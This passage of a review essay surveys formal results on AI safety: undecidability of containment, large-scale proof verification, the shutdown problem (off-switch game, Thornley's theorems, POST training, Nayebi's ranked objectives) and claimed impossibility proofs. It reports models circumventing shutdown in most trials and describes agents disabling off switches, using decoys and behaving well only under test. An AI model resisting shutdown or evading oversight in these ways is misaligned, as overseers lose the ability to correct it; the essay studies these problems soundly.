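Time limits are another way around the theorem. If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can determine whether it performs a forbidden act by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. But Pérez-Acle proves that any much faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives in time for the program to act on it is wrong.

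Such cases rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden act. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results would offer little reassurance if a capable AI were writing programs to get past the test, since it could easily make them wait until the test ended before acting.

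### Fox on the limits of Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, and give "harm humans" as an example of a property it makes undecidable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, whereas containment may also depend on how the program computes it. For example, two programs could give the same output for every input, even though one of them writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only the other program is contained. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether an algorithm could tell such programs apart.

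Fox makes a similar argument about intelligence and moral behaviour. A program that took a year to answer each question might not count as intelligent, and one that deliberated until an accident had happened would not count as moral. Rice's theorem doesn't apply if speed is part of the definition of either property.

Fox agrees that Rice's theorem applies if harm depends only on the output, which is how Fox reads Alfonseca and colleagues. The objection also doesn't affect their HaltHarm proof, which reduces the halting problem to harm directly, without Rice's theorem. However, the proof would have to change under Fox's stricter definition of containment. Running T could itself write a secret into memory, so the second step of HaltHarm would no longer be the only one that could break the rules.

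Fox still expects containment to be undecidable. Fox's evidence is five role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky succeeded in three. Those results are a good reason to distrust human gatekeepers, but they have no bearing on whether an algorithm can decide containment.

### Building systems from parts that people have proved safe

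Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that developers should build the guarantee into the architecture instead of trying to check a finished system. Developers would start with components that have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every resulting system would then have the property, and there could be infinitely many such systems.

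This works most easily for halting. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply a judge function that determines whether each output is acceptable for its input. Alignment then becomes decidable, though checking that many inputs is infeasible in practice.

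Melo and colleagues therefore also propose a filter. The system runs the judge on each output before using it, and replaces any output that fails with a default that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output used satisfies the judge, but a system that often falls back on the default may not be very useful.

Loops can break the guarantee, because a language model produces one token at a time and might never produce the token that ends its answer. Developers therefore impose a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly also needs a limit, or a final state it cannot leave. Even with such a limit, a judge that checks outputs one at a time could miss harm that several outputs cause together. For example, an agent might order, in separate steps, two chemicals that are harmless until mixed.

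Melo and colleagues leave the judge undefined and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. The missing definition also affects their plan to build aligned systems from aligned parts. If two programs each halt, it is easy to prove that running one after the other will also halt. Nobody has a comparable rule for harmlessness, as the example of the chemicals illustrates.

### Finite systems and self-modification

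Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite systems that always halt does not solve the problem. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, although the search could take impractically long. But no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems.

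This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. He proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement describing a complete record of its run, from start to halt. A finite structure that fits the description exists exactly when the machine halts. Deciding whether the description is false in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

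Developers don't need a certificate for every possible finite system if they are going to build only one of them. Gumbau Mezquita's answer is that a self-improving AI might turn itself into another. The paper represents self-modification by a rule Φ that takes a program and produces its successor, and derives a second result from Rice's theorem. It makes these assumptions:

- Safety depends only on what a program computes, and a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe.
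- What the successor computes depends only on what the original program computes.
- Φ turns the program that never gives any output into another unsafe one.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

A program is called stable if it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The program that never gives any output is stable, and the safe program with an unsafe successor is not. Some programs are therefore stable and others are not, and stability depends only on what a program computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is stable.

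Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. That doesn't follow, because the theorem is again about all programs. Suppose "safe" means always giving an answer, which the paper uses as an example. Let Φ replace each program with one that first runs the old program on the input 0. If the result is 0, the new program loops forever. Otherwise it returns the old program's answer to the current input, plus one. This rule turns the program that always answers 0 into one that never answers, so all the assumptions hold and stability is undecidable. But the program that always answers 1 becomes one that always answers 2, then one that always answers 3, and so on. It computes something new after every modification, yet it's easy to prove that every version always gives an answer.

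That program is not an AI, and predicting how a real self-improving system will change may be beyond anyone's ability. But the theorem doesn't establish this, so it would have to be shown by studying such systems. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that designers can restrict Φ to a small set of permitted changes. If none of those changes can make a safe system unsafe, the theorem doesn't apply, though the system can then improve itself less. Alternatively, the system can stop after each change and wait to be checked again.

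Gumbau Mezquita raises a further objection to having one AI supervise another: an adequate supervisor would have to be as powerful as the system it supervised, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This is a problem for a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the other system will do, but one that only checks proofs can be much simpler. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker is a small program that people have verified, and that it rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI that writes the proofs sometimes produces nonsense.

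### What software verification has achieved

Until recently, proofs about real software were rare because they took so much work. The best-known one is about seL4, the kernel (the central part) of an operating system. Its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of code do what their specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and fixed some of them before completing the proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

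Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests libraries by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs through small test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or the failure of a built-in check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all.

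Claude found a proof for each of 239 programs. This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem, which rules out a single method that works for every program. The programs were ordinary software in general-purpose languages, which counts strongly against the claim that verification is useful only in narrow fields such as train scheduling.

The guarantees apply only to the code that these test programs reach, and they depend on an accurate mathematical model of the processor and the operating system. They also concern conventional software, such as a library, which consists of instructions that programmers wrote for a known purpose. The behaviour of a neural network depends on billions of weights that nobody chose individually, so a proof about the software that runs a network need not establish anything about the advice the network will give.

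### The missing definition of harm

Claude could prove that a program never crashes because "crash" has an exact definition, which harm to people lacks. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that this problem is already solved, since they stipulate that HarmHumans() is harmful. Pérez-Acle likewise says that the forbidden act in the model is a specified event and "not a model of harm".

Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben on how ambiguous the word "harm" is. It isn't clear whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm. Almost any action could lead to harm, so a machine would also need a threshold for how likely the harm has to be, and a threshold of zero would prevent it from doing anything.

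Even with an agreed definition of harm, proving that a system would never contribute to it would require a formal model of how the world responds to the system, including what its readers will do. Harm usually depends on what happens after the program has produced its output. The same description of a poison might help a doctor save a patient or help someone commit a murder. For now, people can prove that a program follows narrower rules that they know how to state exactly, such as never opening a network connection or never writing outside its own folder.

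## Theorems about agents that accept shutdown

If an AI agent reliably accepted shutdown, its operators could stop it whenever they disliked what it was doing, even if nobody had defined harm exactly or foreseen the problem. Several theorems imply that agents with ordinary-looking preferences will tend to interfere with their off switch, but others show that agents with less usual preferences or objectives will leave it alone.

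### The corrigibility problem

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave the problem its standard form in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists what they required of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
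- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

The agent must also do its ordinary job well, since a machine that did nothing would be easy to control but useless.

One natural design gives the agent two goals, which *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls the on-goal and the off-goal. The agent follows the on-goal until someone presses the button and the off-goal afterwards. Each goal is expressed as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

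Setting the two scales is difficult. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10. If shutting down after someone presses the button is worth 2, the agent loses 8 from a press, so it has a reason to prevent one. If shutting down is worth 12, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. According to *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), Soares and colleagues proved, roughly, that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to prevent or cause a press.

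Armstrong proposed utility indifference, a method that adds a correcting term so that the agent always values shutting down exactly as much as continuing. This removes its incentive to cause or resist shutdown, but also leaves it with no reason to keep the button working. If it expects a utility of 10 whether or not it is shut down, and disconnecting the button would save effort worth 0.1, the agent will disconnect it. It also has no reason to build the button into any successor it creates. Soares and colleagues pointed out several ways such agents fail to be safely stoppable, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds that the method doesn't ensure honesty.

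### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to benefit a human but which doesn't know exactly what the human wants. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. In the simplest version, the human knows what the action is worth, allows it if the value is positive, and otherwise switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

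Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| Robot's move | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action only when it is bad. If U is the action's unknown value, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U (the value of acting immediately) or 0 (the value of not acting). Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

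Human mistakes weaken the result. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot waits only if e is below 40%. A robot that was 95% sure that the action was good would wait only if e were below 5%. With equal stakes, the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it would by acting alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

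A robot may not accept shutdown even when the human is rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a caveat from the original paper, that a robot with another source of the same information may disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. Nayebi also cites Andrew Garber and colleagues, who found that when neither the human nor the robot sees everything, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

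*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two more reasons why a robot might not defer. First, it might not value learning. Free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximises it, but an agent with another decision rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst case, may prefer to stay ignorant. Second, a robot that does value learning might still fail to learn what people want. If its initial beliefs rule out our real preferences, it may interpret a press of the button as an accident. The calculation in the table still holds, but these objections limit its guarantee to robots with suitable beliefs about people.

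### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so his theorems cover more agents than those of Soares and colleagues. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. A lottery gives each possible trajectory a probability, based on the agent's beliefs. The three theorems use the following premises.

| Premise | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
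|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, it ranks one at least as high as the other | 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step, and uses this to work out which lottery each action gives | 1 |
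| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X and a smaller chance of Y | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button if everything else stays the same | 1 |
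| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with equal achievement at every step and the same time of shutdown | 3 |
| Patience | It gives up some achievement now for a large enough gain later, and refuses a gain now that costs enough later | 3 |

Theorem 1 says that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one. The agent can also leave the button alone, and its choice affects only how likely a press is. Suppose the probability is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers to keep running ranks the 10% lottery highest, and because it has no reluctance to interfere, it tries to prevent a press.

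This conclusion would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Theorem 2 shows that a useful agent can rarely lack a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts on either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer on trajectories of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts on a short trajectory and 2 on a long one. It prefers 4 facts on a short trajectory to 3, so it must also prefer them to 2 on a long one. Each long trajectory can therefore tie with at most one short one, and the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

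In Theorem 3, Thornley represents achievement at each step by a number and proves that a patient agent will sometimes sacrifice earlier achievement to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and doesn't care about an idle step just before shutdown. For this agent, finding 50 facts and shutting down at step 2 is as good as finding 50, idling and shutting down at step 3. It prefers finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to either of these. The agent will therefore give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at step 2. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

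Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions. For each premise, he asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it. One obvious candidate is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but he doubts that anyone could verify that the training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the tricks it met in training and then use a new one, such as a decoy button or a misleading argument. Its dislike might also be too weak to resist an unusually large reward.

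Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that continuing may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it. This is a fair objection to using the theorems to support the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, because they don't show that an agent will ignore people's wishes. But Thornley wants a safeguard for cases where training has failed to make the agent care about those wishes.

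Experiments don't settle whether current systems behave as the theorems predict. In a test Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions.

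### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes dropping the Completeness premise. An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two options only if it is indifferent between them, and any small improvement to one option will then make the agent prefer it. People's lack of preference often survives such improvements. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music will usually still be undecided if the law firm adds £100 to its offer. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and Completeness rules it out.

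*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The fact-finding agent would still rank the six short trajectories against each other, and the six long ones, which gives 30 preferences. But it would have no preference in the 36 pairs that mix the lengths. No utility function could represent this pattern, because a long trajectory would need the same utility as both a short trajectory with 3 facts and a short one with 4, and those two have different utilities.

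Real agents face uncertainty, so they choose between lotteries. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how probable each trajectory length is. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) compare this to how a person might act if they were certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying at any moment. In a test question that illustrates the rule, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend some effort on making an early shutdown less likely.

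| Choice | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Delay shutdown | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will delay shutdown. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each length of time before shutdown. Doing nothing scores 4 instead of the 3 from delaying if shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 8 if it comes late, so the agent does nothing. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds the scores without weighting them by probability, which gives 13 for doing nothing and 11 for delaying.

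The rule stops the agent from giving anything up to change the time of shutdown, but a neutral agent would still delay shutdown if doing so also improved the speech at both lengths. The rule also applies only to choices between options that leave the same lengths possible, so it doesn't cover an action that the agent is certain will rule out early shutdown.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested a reward meant to produce POST. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. On the *i*th run its reward for a coin is

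λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most that the agent could collect on a trajectory of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of times it has already chosen that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long trajectory on its first two runs has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward instead chooses a length at random and then collects as much as possible.

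Cullen and colleagues used the method on larger neural networks and on new grids. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0 to 1 by how evenly an agent chose between two lengths. Agents with the new reward scored about 0.75, compared with 0 for agents with an ordinary reward. They also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, up from 64–67%, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

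The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports on two small language models trained on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks with fixed shutdown times. The team then tested the models on 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech. Unlike the training questions, these involved probabilities.

| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown, before → after training | Share of questions where delaying was the likeliest answer, before → after |
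|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The training clearly generalised, but these models still accepted a loss to delay shutdown with a probability of 23% to 30%, which a neutral agent would never do. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, where delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, the rate fell from 91% to 47%. All of these models were picking answers to questions, and none faced a real shutdown.

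Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it makes agents less useful. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent three more steps and lets it collect far more coins. A neutral agent will press it only half the time, however many coins are at stake. Cullen and colleagues avoid penalising this by measuring usefulness relative to the length the agent chose, and they acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by usefulness. The loss is real whenever the agent controls its own running time, but it matters less if people set the running time, since they can give an agent more time when the work is worth it.

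Incomplete preferences might also lead an agent to make bad trades. It might swap a long trajectory with 5 facts for a short one with 3, having no preference between them, and then swap that for a long one with 4, which is worse than what it started with. An agent can avoid this by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already given up, and Sami Petersen has proposed a decision rule that prevents such losses.

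It is unclear whether POST would survive in a capable agent whose other goals had gone wrong. Cullen and colleagues concede that instilling POST robustly might be as hard as alignment. Thornley expects it to be easier because the condition is simple and trainers can observe how long an agent ran, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi keeps a complete ranking of outcomes and changes what the agent values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) links this approach to Thornley's. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of a less important good can make up for the loss of a more important one. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in descending order of importance:

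1. Deference: +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals is.
5. The task: its ordinary usefulness, which lies between −B and B.

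The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives. Because each objective is bounded, large enough gaps between the weights keep a lower-priority objective from outweighing a higher-priority one. If B is 1 and the low-impact penalty is at its strongest, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then adds 14 points to the sum compared with acting without approval, while losses in truthfulness, low impact and task value can subtract at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13.

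Theorem 1 covers a single decision and guarantees that the best policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and then does the task as well as it can. This holds even if the human is irrational. Much of the result follows directly from the objectives, since an agent that gets enough reward for waiting will wait. The theorem's contribution is to specify how large the weights on those objectives must be.

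Nayebi presents the design as a way around a no-go theorem for agents with a single reward. The proof of that theorem assumes that the agent can overwrite its reward with a much larger one, and that some catastrophes earn a positive reward. But the design's weighted sum is also a single reward, so its division into five parts can't explain how it avoids the contradiction. The positive theorems avoid it because they assume an agent that is rewarded directly for deference and has no action that overwrites its reward.

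Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. An agent can defer perfectly to a person who approves harmful actions. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi uses two conditions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). Vigilance means that the human switches the agent off whenever, given what they know, the action is worth less on average than shutdown, so a supervisor who approves requests without reading them is not vigilant. Caution means that shutdown has a non-negative expected value.

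Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds, to objectives that the system has learned imperfectly, and to successors, provided they inherit the same objectives exactly. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But its conditions can be met only if the discount factor γ, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now, is below 1/11. An agent that values later rewards so little can hardly plan, so developers usually choose a discount factor close to 1. The limit follows from three safety margins, each a combination of the weights, that must exceed 2Sγ/(1−γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. One margin is at most the fourth weight, so that weight must exceed the threshold. The other margins then require the second and third weights to exceed the threshold and the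 first to exceed twice the threshold. S must therefore be more than five times the threshold, which is possible only when γ is below the limit.

With γ this small, the bound on failure also grows very quickly, because it multiplies the combined learning and planning error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. For ten rounds, this factor is more than two billion. The theorem also bounds the gradual loss of human control, but over 100 rounds it guarantees only that the chance of losing more than 90% of control is at most 99.6%.

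The claim that people benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It requires the worst expected task value, as long as nothing fails, to be at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the agent would have to achieve the maximum in every situation, and even then the formula allows no error. The single-decision version in Theorem 2 doesn't have this problem and allows a small error.

Nobody has proved that real trained models can learn the five objectives accurately enough. The theorems limit the largest error over all possible histories, whereas tests measure errors on a sample. Nayebi suggests existing measures for each objective, such as a benchmark of truthful answers. He says that the truthfulness and low-impact measures work at the length of a chat, but would need richer data for agents that work for hours. The theorems also assume that the model maximises, or nearly maximises, the weighted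 sum. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the result is still corrigible, for the same reason that containment is undecidable. Checks over a fixed number of steps are still possible.

### The comparison with supersymmetry

Dropping Completeness resembles replacing Lie algebras with graded Lie algebras, which let physicists get around the Coleman–Mandula theorem. In both cases the familiar mathematics is a special case of something broader. Soares and colleagues represented an agent's goals by a utility function, which rules out incomparable outcomes, much as Coleman and Mandula's use of commutators ruled out symmetries between bosons and fermions. The broader mathematics also existed beforehand, as Robert Aumann had published a theory of utility without Completeness in 1962.

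Coleman and Mandula didn't list their assumption about the algebra, and the physicists who evaded their theorem with supersymmetry were working on other problems. Thornley, by contrast, stated Completeness as a premise and then asked what would happen without it. His case is therefore better evidence than supersymmetry that a precise no-go theorem can guide people to a way around it.

The comparison fails on what remains to be done after the proof. Supersymmetry showed that the forbidden combination was mathematically possible, which left experiments to determine whether it occurs in nature. Thornley's proof shows that agents with certain preferences would not give up resources to avoid shutdown, but developers still have to train agents to have those preferences. Unlike an algebra, which satisfies its defining relations exactly, a trained model may follow POST in most cases and violate it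 in the one where shutdown matters.

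## Proposed proofs that alignment is impossible

The shutdown theorems concern one safety property, but other proposed proofs seem to count against alignment in general. These proofs start from the geometry of neural networks, from voting theory, or from the probabilities that language models assign to their outputs. Most rule out perfect alignment, and whether they also rule out alignment that is good enough depends on their premises.

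### Five kinds of impossibility result

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results and sorts them by the mechanism that makes each goal unreachable.

| Mechanism | Why the goal fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No formal procedure settles every case | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | A chess player who loses may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well |
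| Induction | Limited experience fits many different rules | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Tradeoffs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem about voting |
| Intractability | A solution takes too much time or memory | Shallow networks need far more units than deep ones for some tasks |

Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several of the entries as unproved and note restrictive conditions on others. Some theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that limit their application. For example, the argument that people cannot fully explain an AI system's decisions depends on treating an explanation as a formal proof. Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot control advanced AI concerns perfect control, and applies equally to controlling another person or oneself.

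Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100% guarantees of safety are impossible but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. The first claim needs qualifying, because Claude's no-crash proofs do give guarantees if the proofs' model of the machine is accurate.

Some impossibility theorems hold only under stated conditions. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a language model as bidders competing to shape an answer. When the parts contest a fact that they all hold, no way of combining their reports can at once be truthful, avoid excess confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. This obstacle disappears if they don't contest the fact. Karpowicz adds that excess confidence doesn't make an answer false.

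### The Alignment Trap and safe policies with no volume

The Alignment Trap, an argument from 2025, is much more sweeping. It concerns policies, the rules by which a system turns inputs into actions, and consists of five claims:

- Geometric: safe policies take up no volume in the space of a network's possible weights, so training will never find one.
- Computational: checking whether a policy is safe is intractable.
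- Statistical: learning to avoid a disaster that has probability p takes more than 1/p real-world samples.
- Informational: the rules of safe behaviour contain more arbitrary detail than any feasible network can store.
- Dynamic: training that makes a system more capable generally makes it less safe.

The first two claims are more purely mathematical, while the last three depend on empirical premises that may be false. Developers can construct examples of a rare disaster instead of waiting for one, as airlines do in flight simulators. A system can look up rules it hasn't stored. Understanding instructions better can make a system both more capable and safer.

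A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume. For example, a line on a page has no area, so a point chosen at random on the page has probability zero of being on the line. The Alignment Trap's proof that safe policies have measure zero contains a mistake. It counts a policy as safe if its safety margin is at least some fixed amount, and assumes that the margin varies continuously with the weights. But if a policy's margin is larger than required, any small enough change to the weights leaves it safe, so the safe policies around it fill a region with positive volume. Suppose a network has one weight w, outputs wx for inputs x between 0 and 1, and is dangerous if the output exceeds 1. If the required margin is 0.2, every weight from 0 to 0.8 is safe, and that interval has length 0.8.

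An experiment offered in support of the claim that safe policies have measure zero is evidence against it. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, the threshold for safety. If safe policies had measure zero, random sampling should have found none.

Safe policies could still have measure zero under a stricter definition, such as one that requires a weight to have an exact value. Even then, training might approach them, because it doesn't pick policies at random. Suppose the only safe setting of two weights x and y is x = y = 0, and the training error is x² + y². That setting is a single point, which has zero area, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, can halve both weights at every step. After ten steps, they are about a thousand times closer to zero.

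The Alignment Trap rules this out with an axiom that almost every training path that starts outside the safe set never enters it. That is plausible for paths chosen without regard to the target, but gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the error. In the example, training may never land exactly on the target, which matters only if safety must be exact. It soon enters the small disc of settings within 0.01 of the target.

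The argument also extends the measure-zero claim to policies that are allowed a small error, but the proof treats the safe set for a larger permitted error as contained in the safe set for a smaller one. The reverse is true, because raising the permitted error from 0.1% to 1% can only add policies to the safe set.

The argument supports only a weaker claim, that safe policies may be rare and training is unlikely to find them unless the error it reduces is a good measure of safety. In the example, the error was zero exactly at the safe setting. Developers of real systems have to use substitutes such as people's ratings, and a policy can score well on those without being safe.

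### Hard to verify in the worst case

The claim about verification is better founded. Its proof starts with a logical formula in true-or-false variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The policy is completely safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning that every input makes it true. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete, so an algorithm that did it in polynomial time for every formula would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, which is a weaker hypothesis than the ones refuted in October 2026.

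A problem that is hard in general can be easy for systems designed to be checked. For example, a formula written as a list of clauses, as in SAT problems, is a tautology only if every clause contains some variable together with its negation, which a program can check in one pass. Rewriting an arbitrary formula in this form may make it exponentially longer, so this doesn't solve the general problem. But a designer can choose the easy form from the start, though this may limit what the system can do.

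The result also concerns almost perfect safety. A formula that fails on only one input gives a policy that is unsafe on one input in 2ᵐ, so the proof works only if the permitted error rate is below 1/2ᵐ. "The Alignment Trap" argues that powerful systems will need an error rate of one in a billion or less. At one in a billion, the proof covers only inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can test all 537 million of those. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

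That calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. The Alignment Trap reasonably objects that a capable misaligned system might behave well in tests and later seek out its own rare failure cases. This is a reason to want proofs instead of tests, and the worst-case theorem does not rule out proofs about systems designed to be verified. But today's large networks were not designed that way, and no fast general method will verify all of them unless P = NP.

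### Arrow's theorem and training on human preferences

Arguments from voting theory concern a different problem, disagreement among people about what a system should do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models, combines many people's judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score responses to fit their choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

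In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a certain set of conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains these conditions for AI researchers.

| Condition | What it requires | How designers can relax it |
|---|---|---|
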